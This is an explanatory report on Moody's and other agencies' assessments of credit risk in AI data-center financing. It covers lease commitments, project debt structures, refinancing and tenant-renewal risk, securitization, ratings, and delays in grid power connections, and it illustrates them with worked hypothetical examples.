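# Moody's assessment of credit risks in AI data-center financing, as reported in May 2026

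## The Moody's statements behind the May 2026 news, and how data centers are financed

Moody's Ratings is one of the three large credit rating agencies, which publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. (Its parent, Moody's Corporation, also owns Moody's Analytics, a separate research and software business.) Since 2024, analysts at Moody's Ratings have warned about the debt that pays for data centers, the buildings full of servers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud services. They doubt whether tenants will still want the capacity when their leases end and whether there will be enough electricity to run it, and they ask who would take the loss if demand or power falls short.

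Many readers learned of these warnings in the last days of May 2026 from *662 Billion Reasons To Worry*, an article on the financial news site ZeroHedge. It linked Moody's worries about data-center funding to an attempt by Apollo, an investment firm, to find lenders for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. A blogger's summary of the article, *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* (2026), dates from 30 May. According to the summary, the Anthropic package came to $36 billion, and the $662 billion is Moody's total for data-center leases that large US technology companies have signed but do not yet show on their balance sheets.

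The Anthropic deal was new, but Moody's had published its figure three months earlier, on 23 February. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the figure in Fortune two days later, in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*.

Moody's broader warnings began even earlier. They appear in two podcast episodes, *Huge demand for data centers right now masks underlying credit risks* (2024) and *How Data Centers Are Defying Growth Risks*; a yearly outlook for the sector, publicly available in Portuguese translation as *Perspectiva de 2026* (2026); and the accounting report with the lease figure, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026).

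| Date | Publication | Main figure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | Moody's podcast with the analyst John Medina | More than $2 trillion of investment in new capacity worldwide over five years |
| 7 May 2025 | Moody's podcast with Medina and his colleague Ryan Wobbrock | Possibly more than $2 trillion over four years |
| 12 January 2026 | Moody's outlook for 2026 | At least $3 trillion over five years |
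| 23 February 2026 | Moody's accounting report | $662 billion of leases that five US companies had signed but that had not yet begun |

The podcast dates from May 2025, a year before the news of May 2026. This is easy to miss because neither Moody's notes for the episode nor its web page *Data centers* has a date, and in June 2026 the page still featured the episode, next to five reports and a mention of a "recently concluded" campaign. An outside listing of the series, *Moody's Talks*, dates the episode to 7 May 2025, and a list of earlier research in the January outlook dates the five reports to between 5 and 13 May 2025.

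No Moody's report on data-center finance dated May 2026 has been found. The closest match is a recorded webinar, *Credit trends in recent US data center and GPU financings* (2026), in which Medina and four colleagues discussed loans for buildings and for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Moody's doesn't give the month of the webinar.

### One project from first loan to last

The technology companies that use the most computing capacity, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. They used to build and own their data centers but now rent more of them. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia Business School, gives several reasons: building now costs more than the cash their businesses bring in, leasing is quicker, and a tenant can leave later if its needs change. The landlord and its lenders then depend on the tenant's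 continued demand for computing.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a data center at about $11 million per megawatt of electrical capacity, the industry's measure of size. The computers inside cost more than the building, accounting for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total for a 200-megawatt AI training site. Hyperscalers pay for most of that equipment with their own money, and most of the outside debt finances the real estate.

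To see how the debt works, suppose a developer plans a building of about 90 megawatts, which would cost $1 billion at that price.

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that owns this one building and borrows against it. The developer puts in $300 million and banks lend the SPV $700 million. Van Nieuwerburgh reckons that debt covers close to 70% of the cost of data-center real estate, so the split is realistic.
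2. Before construction starts, a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease that will bring in $100 million a year after running costs. The trade calls this pre-leasing. The banks lend because the tenant has signed.
3. The builders finish, the tenant moves its servers in, and rent begins.
4. The SPV pays off the banks with a new long-term loan of $700 million at 6% interest. From here on the rent repays the lender.

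The developer's yearly income depends on how fast the SPV pays down that last loan. To clear it within the 15 years of the lease, the SPV must pay about $72 million a year, which leaves the developer $28 million of the rent. If the lender instead sets the payments as though the loan ran for 25 years, they drop to about $55 million a year and the developer keeps $45 million. But the SPV then still owes $403 million when the lease ends, and it must find a new lender when it may have no tenant.

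In its January outlook, Moody's noted a growing number of financings of the safer type, in which the debt is fully repaid by the end of the first lease, and expected first leases to keep stretching beyond 15 years to allow this. Moody's found that long-term investors have become more comfortable with construction risk but usually won't rely on a lease being renewed. However, another rating agency, KBRA, wrote in January 2026 that refinancing risk had become more prominent, particularly where borrowers repay only part of a loan during its life. Six weeks after the outlook, Moody's accounting analysts also described hyperscalers moving toward shorter leases with options to renew. The trends toward longer and shorter leases can both be real if they occur in different deals, but they leave lenders with quite different risks.

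### Who loses when something goes wrong

Suppose the building is a year late. The SPV owes $42 million in interest on its $700 million of debt and collects no rent. The developer's money and any penalties the builder owes under the construction contract cover the shortfall first. The banks lose money only if the developer runs out of cash or the lease allows the tenant to cancel. According to the January outlook, some tenants no longer insist that power and other utilities be available before a building counts as complete, and many accept late buildings even though their leases often give them heavy remedies. Moody's thinks this may change once supply catches up with demand, which it expects to take several years in most places.

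A tenant can fail during the lease and stop paying rent early, which lenders call counterparty risk, or it can leave when the lease ends. If the SPV has been paying $72 million a year, the lender has been fully repaid by year 15, so only the developer loses money if the building is empty. With the slower schedule, the lender is still owed $403 million. If the building then sells for $600 million, the lender is repaid in full and the developer keeps $197 million. If it sells for $300 million, the developer gets nothing and the lender loses $103 million.

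A fall in the building's value does no immediate harm to a lender as long as the tenant keeps paying, but it becomes a problem when the loan has to be refinanced. If the finished building in step 4 is worth only $800 million and new lenders will lend at most 70% of its value, they offer $560 million. The SPV owes the banks $700 million, so either the developer finds another $140 million or the SPV defaults.

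Manzi, Georges and colleagues at S&P Global, the parent of Moody's largest competitor, write that after the dot-com boom of around 2000, 50% to 70% of data-center space stood empty in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley, and valuations crashed. They do not expect a repeat soon, because tenants have pre-leased most of the space under construction, but they are concerned about the longer term. Many of the new sites are remote and hard to convert to other uses. Because so many companies signed leases in the same few years, a large share of those leases will expire at about the same time, roughly a decade from now.

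### Where the money comes from

Medina's July 2024 podcast covered seven lending markets exposed to data centers, and a single project can get financing from several of them.

Banks dominate construction lending. In its January outlook, quoted in Insurance Journal (2026), Moody's expects them to keep a "prominent role", while other institutions lend beside them because the sums have grown so large. Much of this lending is project finance, which means the lenders rely on the project's income and assets and have little or no claim on the developer's other businesses, as in the hypothetical SPV example. In October 2026 S&P released a database of 32 North American data-center deals worth $105.3 billion. Project finance made up 58.3% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance*. The database covers only deals that S&P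 rates, so the mix across the whole market may differ.

Large companies can also borrow in their own name by selling bonds, which are loans split into tradable pieces. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company. Equinix and Digital Realty, the two biggest listed data-center landlords in the United States, rely on such bonds. IESE Insight reports that the five largest US hyperscalers had also issued more than $100 billion of corporate bonds by the end of 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years.

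Once a data center is fully leased and earning rent, its owner can pass the debt to bond investors through a securitization. The two main forms are asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). In ABS, a trust holds the owner's interest in a group of data centers and sells notes to investors, who receive the rents and, if the buildings have to be sold, the proceeds. In CMBS, investors receive the payments on a mortgage. Moody's counted about $15 billion of new data-center ABS in the United States in 2025. CMBS backed by a single property or a single borrower reached about $11 billion, up from $3 billion a year earlier. If the tenant leaves, investors in these CMBS have no rent from other landlords to rely on, and Moody's notes that many institutions limit how much they will hold against one tenant or one type of property. Part of the ABS volume that Moody's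 expected for 2026 would replace older ABS notes that were due for refinancing.

Private credit, the last of the main sources, means loans from investment funds and insurers that bypass both banks and the public bond market. It may become the largest source of outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an August 2025 Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' computing will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. The hyperscalers would cover about 48% from their own cash flow, while private credit would supply $800 billion, corporate bonds $200 billion, and securitization $150 billion. Estimates of how much private credit is already in data centers vary widely. Manzi and colleagues quote data on about $50 billion of projects that private markets funded between 2021 and May 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh, ten months later, puts the amount at $200 billion to $250 billion. Lending grew fast in between,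 but the two counts probably also use different definitions of private credit.

### What a Moody's rating measures

These lenders often use ratings to judge how likely they are to be repaid. In *Credit ratings*, Moody's defines a rating as a forward-looking opinion of relative credit risk, covering both the chance that a borrower fails to pay on time and the loss if it does. A rating does not cover how easily an investor could sell a bond or how much its price might swing, so a data-center bond can lose a fifth of its market price without any change in its rating.

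Moody's rating scale runs from Aaa down to C. For grades Aa to Caa, Moody's adds a number from 1 (strongest) to 3 (weakest) to rank ratings within each grade. Ratings of Baa3 or higher are investment grade, and ratings of Ba1 or lower are speculative grade, also known as high yield or junk.

| Grade | Credit risk | Examples, January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | Lowest | Microsoft |
| Aa | Very low | Alphabet (Aa2), Meta (Aa3) |
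| A | Low | Amazon (A1) |
| Baa | Moderate | Oracle (Baa2) |
| Ba | Substantial | WULF Compute (Ba2), CoreWeave (Ba3) |
| B | High | |
| Caa to C | Very high, down to debt in default | |

CoreWeave rents out AI computing power, and WULF Compute owns data centers in New York State. Their place in the table matters because some funds concentrate on investment-grade debt, so a project that reaches Baa3 has more potential lenders. Many projects do not reach it. In October 2026, MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), a reprint from Forbes, put the year's junk bonds for US data centers at $37 billion, more than four times the total for 2025.

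Moody's takes a rating action when it assigns, raises, lowers or confirms a rating, or places one under review for a possible change. *CASE STUDY* describes one such action, Moody's first rating of WULF Compute. The analysts considered how dependable the company's leases were, what its contracts protected it against, how much construction remained, its small number of tenants and its limited experience in the business. They assigned a Ba2 rating, which investors can use to compare the company's credit risk with that of other borrowers.

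A research comment discusses an industry or an accounting problem and does not change any rating. Both the January outlook and the February report carry a notice that they announce no rating action, and a podcast cannot change a rating either. Moody's therefore did not downgrade anyone in the publications behind the May 2026 headlines that described it as raising fears. The January publication is an outlook for an industry, but Moody's also attaches an outlook to an individual rating, such as Oracle's "negative", to show which way the rating is more likely to move.

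Most issuers of the debt Moody's rates agreed to pay it before it assigned any rating, according to the legal notices in its February report. Critics of this issuer-pays model say it gives an agency reason to please the companies that pay it, especially since they can choose a competitor instead. When the venture that owns Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025, only S&P rated them, though this is not evidence that anyone shopped for a better rating. In its defense, Moody's says it keeps its sales staff separate from its analysts and publishes its rating methods.

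The data-center boom has been good for the rating business. In its remarks on the fourth quarter of 2025, Moody's reported that revenue from rating private credit had grown by nearly 60% over the year. Warning about this debt goes against Moody's commercial interest, which is a reason to take the warnings seriously. Still, Moody's risks much less business by criticizing an industry in a research comment than by downgrading a client that pays for its rating.

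## The $2 trillion forecast and doubts about future computing needs, 2024 to May 2025

In July 2024, Moody's forecast $2 trillion of data-center investment over five years, or about $400 billion a year if spread evenly. In podcast notes in May 2025, it shortened the period to four years, which implies about $500 billion a year, but it used weaker wording, saying that investment "could top" $2 trillion.

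Between the two podcasts, Moody's published a higher figure. *Perspectiva 2025* (2025), its outlook released on 14 January, put the investment needed through 2028 at about $2.5 trillion. The May notes do not explain the return to $2 trillion. One possible reason is that the January figure is the investment needed to meet demand if construction were unconstrained, but shortages of electrical equipment, grid connections and skilled workers were already limiting it.

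All these sums cover much more than buildings. The January outlook splits its total into servers and other computing equipment, data centers with their electrical and mechanical systems, and new power capacity. A July 2024 infographic, *Data centers will require more than $2 trillion*, also covered the whole supply chain, with hyperscalers paying most of the bill. Moody's Asia-Pacific forecast allows a rough check. TechNode Global reported that Moody's expected $564 billion of investment to raise the region's capacity from 10,500 to 24,800 megawatts by 2028, or about $39 million per added megawatt. That is more than three times the $11 million per megawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a data center without its computers, and close to the $41 million per megawatt of his fully equipped AI training site.

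Hyperscalers buy most of their servers with their own money, so the $2 trillion is not the amount of debt at risk. It matters to lenders because it shows how much capacity the industry may add before anyone knows how much the world will need. Moody's raised this doubt as early as its description of the 2024 podcast, which said that actual customer demand and better technology could limit the capacity needed over the longer term. The notes for the May 2025 episode named uncertain computing needs and huge energy requirements as possible long-term credit risks for developers, landlords and investors. Moody's explained its reasoning in reports it published around the same time.

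### How a shortage can end in empty buildings

Moody's found that every hyperscaler was short of data centers in spring 2025 and expected the shortage to last through the year, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody’s AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. The big AI laboratories were limiting their customers' usage. A lender might well have asked why computing needs in the 2030s should matter for a building leased before construction starts.

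Doubts about future computing needs matter because the building, the lease and the equipment last for different lengths of time. Moody's gives data centers a useful life of 15 years or more, and the structure can stand for decades. Hyperscalers' leases traditionally ran 10 to 15 years, according to GlobeSt's *AI spurs shorter data center leases* (2026). Tenants want better chips after only a few years, so they may replace them two or three times during a 15-year lease. When the lease ends, the tenant has to decide whether the building suits the next generation of chips. The shortage of 2025 makes it likely that the tenant will want the building at the start of the lease, but it gives the lender little evidence about what will happen at the end.

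Nobody can say with confidence what a particular data center will earn in 2040, because the range of plausible outcomes is wide even for 2030. McKinsey, the consultancy, drew up three scenarios for AI data centers between 2025 and 2030. In the lowest, the world adds 78 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of $3.7 trillion, and in the highest it adds 205 gigawatts for $7.9 trillion.

The most familiar risk is overbuilding. In its report on large projects, Moody's wrote that growth in hyperscale capacity would eventually level off, but that the turning point had become harder to identify now that AI campuses were adding to demand. Connect CRE's *Data Center Scale-Up Continues* (2025) reported that Moody's thought global capacity might be growing by 20% or more a year late in the decade. At that rate, a small error in timing is expensive. If the market is full and developers keep adding 20% a year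 for two years after demand stops growing, capacity will exceed demand by 44%, and about 30% of all space will be empty.

Developers might react faster than that. S&P Global argues that the industry can respond quickly to a surplus because a data center takes only 12 to 14 months to build once permitted. Stopping new projects limits the surplus but doesn't help lenders to existing buildings. Pre-leasing gives them more protection, and Moody's expected it to prevent a significant surplus of empty space in 2025. A hyperscaler that has signed a lease must pay even for capacity it turns out not to need, so the surplus affects the landlord only when the lease expires.

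Demand could fall short if businesses adopt AI slowly or if new laws limit it. The January outlook mentions rules on disinformation, copyright and privacy, which could restrict AI use enough to leave data centers without a purpose. Manzi and colleagues note that cloud computing and data storage might fill some of the space, but they find this argument weaker as more demand comes from complex AI work.

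Even without a surplus of data centers, a building can lose its tenant if newer ones suit the equipment better. Tenants can fit more of the smaller servers into the same space, but these give off more heat, so an old data center may have plenty of room but too little power or cooling. Manzi and colleagues also expect that running finished AI models for users may require sites close to cities, which would leave large, specialized buildings elsewhere with few prospective tenants. In the newest designs, Moody's noted, some developers were installing waterless cooling systems that nobody had yet tested over the decades they would need to last.

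Overbuilding and obsolescence can both hurt the lender by leading tenants not to renew their leases. Tenants may leave for other reasons, such as having built their own data centers or merged with a company that has spare space. Renewal terms were also moving in tenants' favor. According to the January outlook, developers eager to win hyperscalers were offering shorter first leases, followed by shorter extensions at the tenant's option. If an extension has a fixed rent, the tenant will take it when market rents have risen and will leave or bargain when they have fallen. The landlord therefore bears the full loss when the market is weak but gets only part of the gain when it is strong.

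A landlord can often keep a building competitive by spending money on it, but this may leave less cash for its lenders even if the tenant stays. Moody's treated that expense as a separate risk and considered it greatest for "turnkey" data centers, which the landlord rents out with working power and cooling equipment. In a "powered shell," the landlord provides little beyond the structure and a power connection, so the tenant pays for most later changes. Long leases with hyperscalers usually pass electricity costs on to the tenant, and Moody's saw reinvestment in the building as the main cost left with the landlord.

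### A fall in rent under three repayment schedules

Medina said later in 2025 that the test for lenders is whether the debt gets "paid off in that lease term" or repayment depends on the tenant renewing. *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks*, a blog post from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, quotes him as saying that lenders often face renewal risk.

The hypothetical building from the previous section shows how weaker demand for computing could reduce a data center's value. It cost $1 billion, earns $100 million a year after running costs, and carries a $700 million loan at 6% interest. If the 15-year lease ends and the next tenant pays a third less, income drops to $67 million. If buyers still pay ten times yearly income for a data center, as they would have at the start, the building's value falls from $1 billion to $667 million.

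| Repayment schedule | Yearly payment during the lease | Debt left after 15 years | Result if the owner sells for $667 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment within the lease | $72 million | None | Owner keeps $667 million |
| Payments set as though the loan ran for 25 years | $55 million | $403 million | Lender gets all its money back, owner keeps $264 million |
| Interest only | $42 million | $700 million | Lender loses $33 million, owner gets nothing |

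The fall in rent costs $333 million in every row, and the repayment schedule determines who bears it. If the loan was interest-only, the owner loses the $300 million it would otherwise have had left, and the lender loses the rest. Otherwise, the owner takes the whole loss.

An owner who would rather keep the building needs a new loan. Lenders will offer 70% of the lower value, or $467 million. That covers the $403 million still owed on the 25-year schedule, so a balance at the end of the lease need not lead to a loss. The interest-only borrower is $233 million short and may default, even though the building has a tenant and earns more than the $42 million of interest.

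If the building also needs $200 million of new electrical and cooling equipment before the new tenant will pay the lower rent, a buyer will offer only about $467 million for it. The lender on the 25-year schedule still recovers its $403 million from a sale, but a new loan at 70% of the building's value would raise only $327 million, so the owner would have to add cash to refinance. The interest-only lender loses $233 million, a third of what it lent.

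Borrowers have good reason to prefer the riskier interest-only loan, which leaves the owner $58 million a year during the lease, compared with $28 million under full repayment.

Interest-only debt is common in securitizations. According to GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS*, issuers of data-center ABS typically expect to repay the notes after five or seven years and do not pay down the principal before then. In IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025*, Brian O'Hara of the fund manager Janus Henderson said the usual CMBS loan runs for two years, with three one-year extensions and no repayment of principal.

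These debts come due long before a 15-year lease ends, which makes them safer than the bottom row of the table suggests. A lender who refinances the building in year 5 can still count on ten years of rent. But if the owner keeps refinancing without reducing the debt, each new lender has fewer years of rent left, and the last one before the lease expires is in the same position as the interest-only lender in the example. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the owner to pay down the debt as the lease runs. Jon Salzinger, another member of the IFR panel, said that bonds backed by a 15-year lease would typically be repaid this way.

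### Developers, landlords and investors

Developers are the first to take on debt. They borrow during construction and collect rent only once the building opens, so in January 2025 Moody's expected their debt to rise relative to their income over the next 12 to 18 months and then stay high. The strain should ease when tenants move in. A developer's risk from changing computing needs then depends on what it promised to win the tenant and whether it keeps or sells the building. Moody's was also concerned about new tenants such as AI and cryptocurrency startups, which need a lot of computing but often have weak credit, and thought landlords would have to ask them for additional security. It warned in January that new tariffs could raise costs and slow construction, and in May that abrupt changes in tariff policy made costs and schedules hard to forecast.

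Many developers refinance once a data center is complete. In June 2024 Vantage Data Centers raised £600 million from the first data-center asset-backed securities (ABS) deal outside the United States, and planned to use the money to refinance £480 million of debt on two facilities in Cardiff, Wales. Such a deal repays the earlier lenders and leaves the new investors with the uncertainty about who will rent the buildings in ten years.

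Landlords hold the buildings for longer. Among them, Moody's has written most about real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own rental property and pay out most of their taxable income to shareholders. Because they keep little of what they earn, they need outside money to grow. In July 2024 Moody's predicted at least five more years of strong demand from their tenants, according to Persall, in *Tenant demand for data center REITs to remain robust*. Moody's saw a significant risk of obsolescence over time but judged Digital Realty and Equinix better equipped than most of their peers to respond.

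Ten months later Moody's was more worried. It wrote that supply was rising and that technology was advancing fast enough to threaten projects as well as existing buildings. It still thought the REITs it rated could manage any increase in vacancies or drop in rents, because they had grown at a measured pace, owned diversified portfolios, and held properties where resources were scarce.

This makes sense for companies of their kind. A REIT with many tenants loses a small part of its income when one leaves, whereas an SPV with one building and one tenant loses all of it. Where land or power is hard to get, a competitor cannot easily build a newer data center nearby, so an old one stays useful for longer. The big REITs also share the cost of large projects. In October 2024 Equinix formed a joint venture worth more than $15 billion with the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Canada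 Pension Plan Investment Board, which would both bear part of any loss.

The "measured" growth is open to question, though. Ranjini Venkatesan, who covers the sector at Moody's, said on a podcast by the industry association Nareit that Digital Realty and Equinix had invested an average of 5.5% of their gross assets a year over three years, which she called high. The REITs also rent to many small and medium-sized customers, whose leases last only two to four years, according to the January outlook. Such customers pay more per kilowatt, but a fall in market rents would affect the landlord much sooner than under a 15-year lease. Even so, Moody's later raised its rating of Equinix from Baa2 to Baa1, citing strong demand, according to BriefGlance's *Moody's Elevates Equinix Rating, Citing Data Center Demand*.

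Investors in securitizations cannot change strategy as a REIT can, because their claim is on particular buildings and leases. This market was growing quickly. Moody's counted $9.3 billion of new issues in the first four months of 2025, $4.6 billion of CMBS and $4.7 billion of ABS. Those four months accounted for nearly a fifth of all US issuance since 2018, which KBRA put at $48.69 billion. Moody's warned that the securities would perform worse if tenants wanted less capacity, and that spending on aging buildings could reduce the cash available to investors.

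An investor's exposure depends partly on the type of security. Jay Hu of Moody's told the IFR panel that CMBS carry more refinancing and single-event risk, while ABS benefit from a spread of assets and gradual repayment. GlobalCapital points out, however, that the ABS notes repay no principal before their expected repayment date. Hu was probably referring to the repayment that begins if the issuer misses that date and the rents go to paying down the notes. The notes may have legal terms of 30 or 35 years, and rating agencies assess whether investors will be repaid by then, so a rating can depend on leases that will be signed in the 2040s. S&P caps its ratings of data-center ABS at A+, four steps below the top, and GlobalCapital thinks this caution is right.

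ABS investors also lend more against the same building. For a data center with a single strong tenant on a 15-year lease, Salzinger estimated that ABS could finance 75% of the value and CMBS 65%, and that the ABS debt would cost the borrower about 0.3 percentage points less. For the $1 billion building, that is $750 million of ABS or $650 million of CMBS. If the owner has repaid nothing when the value falls to $667 million, the ABS investors lose $83 million and the CMBS investors lose nothing. The spread of assets that Hu mentioned cannot justify the larger, cheaper loan here, because there is only one building and one tenant.

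None of the panelists expected trouble soon. O'Hara said expiring leases were about 40% below market rents, so an owner who refinances can usually show a new lender higher income than before. Hu agreed that the risk was low for now but thought it would be harder to judge in five to seven years, when more debt comes due. Owners who signed tenants at the high rents of 2025 will not have the same increase in income to show lenders unless rents keep rising.

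### What DeepSeek, Microsoft and later demand showed

Shortly before Moody's published its spring reports, investors saw how quickly expectations about computing needs can change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that an AI model could give good results with much less computing power than its rivals used, and technology shares fell sharply. GlobalCapital's *CMBS data center rent rolls should have standardized disclosures* recounts that the news also interrupted the data-center company Switch's first CMBS sale, which had been getting a warm reception from investors.

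It was unclear how this would affect demand for data centers. S&P Global (2025) suggested in February that cheaper training might speed up a move to smaller models spread over more locations, which could reduce the need for data centers. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected cheaper AI to attract so many new uses that total computing would rise, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Data-center operators agreed in *Will DeepSeek Change Data Center Construction Plans?*, a piece by the construction consultancy FMI. If an answer takes a tenth of the computing it used to, people have to ask for ten times as many answers to keep the same number of servers busy.

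Moody's analysts considered both possibilities. A Moody's events page lists research from early 2025, including reports titled "AI innovations could slow infrastructure spending but accelerate broader adoption" and "AI innovations point to strong spending on IT infrastructure despite macro turmoil". The second report based its forecast on new "reasoning" models, which need more computing because they work through a problem at length before they answer. This reason had little to do with DeepSeek's savings. The chipmaker Nvidia estimated that reasoning models could need more than 100 times as much computing as earlier models. Nvidia had an interest in a high number because it sells the chips, but the AI laboratories' shortage of capacity also suggested that use was growing quickly.

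The other warning sign came from Microsoft, which backed out of a $1 billion data-center investment in spring 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc. The bank UBS concluded that Microsoft, with roughly $175 billion in lease obligations, had most likely overcommitted. The canceled project was small compared with Microsoft's lease commitments. Moody's put commitments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, at $105 billion at the end of 2024, up from $26 billion two years earlier. One cancellation is weak evidence of falling demand, particularly while Microsoft and its competitors were still short of space, but it is better evidence for what Moody's wrote about tenants, because even one of the strongest companies in the world changed its mind about where and when it needed capacity. Moody's also noted that hyperscalers increasingly leased space with options to renew it, sublet it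 or give it up.

Since then, demand has been stronger than the doubters of early 2025 expected. CREFC, a trade association for commercial real estate lenders, puts the capital spending of the five largest US hyperscalers at about $443 billion in 2025, 73% more than the year before. According to S&P's Look Forward Podcast, hyperscalers were on track to spend $625 billion on data centers in 2026, and demand for new capacity still exceeded supply. Spending alone could be a sign of overbuilding, so customers' use of the capacity is a better measure of demand. S&P Global (2026) reported in July 2026 that average utilization had risen over time even as data centers became larger. By January 2026, Moody's had also raised its own forecast to at least $3 trillion over five years.

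By mid-2026, then, the industry had not overbuilt, and cheaper models had not reduced the total need for computing. These figures are much less useful for predicting whether tenants will renew, because few of the leases from the AI boom have ended. A 15-year lease that began in 2025 runs until 2040, but newer hyperscaler leases last only four to six years before the first renewal, according to Moody's figures in Bisnow's *Data Center Transparency, Operating Concerns Raise Alarms In Ballooning CMBS Market*. Some landlords and their lenders will therefore learn around 2030 whether their tenants want to stay.

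## Electricity supply as a credit risk, 2025 to 2026

A new data center earns nothing without electricity, so its owner may miss a debt payment within months of finishing the building. This risk is more immediate than that of a tenant leaving in 2030, because the owner can collect rent until then. In January 2026, Moody's reported that the wait for a grid connection was often longer than the time it takes to build a data center.

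Manzi and colleagues estimate that a gas-fired power plant or an onshore wind farm commonly takes around six years from planning to completion, while constructing a data center takes little more than a year. Demand for connections also exceeds what utilities can supply. By February 2025, data-center companies had asked Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, for 40.2 gigawatts of connections, up from 21.4 gigawatts seven months earlier. New connections there are delayed by several years.

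### From a late connection to a missed payment

Suppose the builders finish the hypothetical 90-megawatt building on time but the utility connects it two years later, while the SPV owes its banks $700 million at 6% interest.

1. The lease treats the building as complete only when it has power, so the tenant pays nothing. The SPV goes without $100 million of rent a year.
2. Interest keeps accruing at $3.5 million a month. If the developer set aside $21 million for delays, that money lasts six months.
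3. For the other 18 months the developer has to find another $63 million. If it cannot, the SPV misses a payment and defaults.
4. Meanwhile the construction loan may fall due. The long-term lender that was going to replace the banks wants to see rent first, so the banks must either extend their loan or demand $700 million that the SPV does not have.
5. If the lease sets a final deadline, the tenant can cancel once it passes. The banks then hold a claim on a building with no power and no tenant.

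S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) warns that defaults are becoming more correlated because data-center operators depend on the same power supplies, equipment makers and permitting rules. If a bank has lent to five developers in one region, for example, all five may be waiting for the same transmission line.

### Who pays while the building waits

The cost of the delay depends on the contracts that the developer signed with its tenant and its utility.

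| Contract term | Who pays during the wait | Main danger for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The building needs power to count as complete, and the tenant can cancel after a deadline | Developer pays the interest | Developer runs out of cash, or the tenant leaves |
| The building needs power to count as complete, but the tenant cannot cancel | Developer pays the interest and collects rent later | Developer runs out of cash |
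| The tenant has waived power as a condition of completion | Tenant pays rent on a building it cannot yet use | Tenant cannot afford the rent |
| The developer has promised the utility payments from a fixed date | Developer pays the utility as well as the interest if the building is late | Developer's cash runs out sooner |

Moody's considers the newer leases, which include the waiver in the third row, a positive change for projects under construction because they offset some of the risk of building so fast. If rent starts at completion, the SPV in the example would collect $100 million a year and could easily pay its $42 million of interest, but the tenant would spend $200 million over two years on an idle building.

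Tenants accept such terms because rent is a small part of what they spend on computing. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices for an AI training site, the computers for 90 megawatts cost about $2.5 billion. Moody's understands that, for the most advanced work, tenants replace their servers every four years. At that rate, the equipment costs roughly $630 million a year, six times the rent. A tenant in a hurry will risk some rent to secure the building, and it can send its chips elsewhere if the power is late.

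The waiver protects the lender only as far as the tenant can pay, and some new leases do not include it. Microsoft could easily pay rent on several buildings without power, but a company with a speculative-grade rating, such as CoreWeave, might be paying it out of the same cash that its other landlords depend on.

Smaller developers were early to face the problem in the last row of the table. In March 2025, S&P Global reported that an independent data-center company had paused a plan in South Carolina because of upfront costs. Utilities also wanted the company to start paying for a set amount of power on a given date, which its representative, Thomson, called "too much risk for our financiers to take on." Hyperscalers would not negotiate without guaranteed power, and the utilities wanted signed contracts before guaranteeing it.

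### Utilities that build for customers who never come

Utilities ask for those commitments because they face the opposite risk, that a data center will close before they recover what they spent to serve it. A regulated utility builds power plants and lines, and a state commission then sets prices that let the utility recover the cost from its customers over decades. Suppose a utility spends $200 million to serve one data center and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. If the data center closes after 12 years, $140 million is still unrecovered. The commission can make households and other businesses pay it, or refuse and leave the utility's shareholders with the loss.

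The energy consultancy RMI found that past "systemic over-forecasting" led utilities to spend billions of dollars on power plants for demand that never appeared, and that existing customers paid for them, according to pv magazine's *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (2025).

Data centers make forecasting harder because they fill with servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. In research quoted by Utility Dive, Moody's pointed out that utilities therefore build capacity that customers reserve now but will use only later. Meanwhile, a hyperscaler may move elsewhere, or a landlord may find too few tenants to meet its power contract. In the second case, an empty building harms both the utility and the landlord's lenders.

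In a report of 8 May 2025, Moody's wrote that US utilities were taking steps to protect themselves from overbuilding and should have time to adjust their plans to actual demand. By July 2024, utilities had already put minimum payments into long-term contracts with data centers. S&P Global reported that month that Moody's objected to offering large customers a discount instead. Moody's thought that other customers might resent paying more for the same service, and that a utility that charged only for the power used would lose income if demand was lower than expected. By December 2025, at least 36 utilities had adopted special terms for large customers, according to *Utilities adopt large load tariffs* (Jaffe, 2025). These terms commonly included upfront fees, long contracts, minimum bills, security deposits and charges for leaving early.

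One of these tariffs applies to customers of AEP Ohio. The utility stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 to study how an expected 30,000 megawatts of extra demand would affect its network. The state's utilities commission (PUCO, 2025) approved the tariff on 9 July 2025 so that other customers would not have to pay for underused lines. The law firm Vorys summarizes the terms in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

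| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centers that add more than 25 megawatts |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of the capacity in the contract, even if the customer uses less (65% under the old tariff) |
| Length | Up to four years to build up demand, then at least eight more years |
| Collateral | More security from customers unless they have ratings of at least A3 from Moody's and A- from S&P, and cash of more than ten times the collateral |
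| Early exit | A fee of three years' minimum charges, available only five years after the build-up period ends |
| Cancellation, or a delay of more than 12 months | Customer repays all of AEP Ohio's construction costs |

A data center that contracts for 90 megawatts and uses 45 may have to pay for 76.5. A customer on the shortest contract saves nothing by leaving at the earliest exit date, because the exit fee equals the three years of minimum charges it would still owe. With their early 2026 credit ratings, Oracle and CoreWeave would both have to post collateral.

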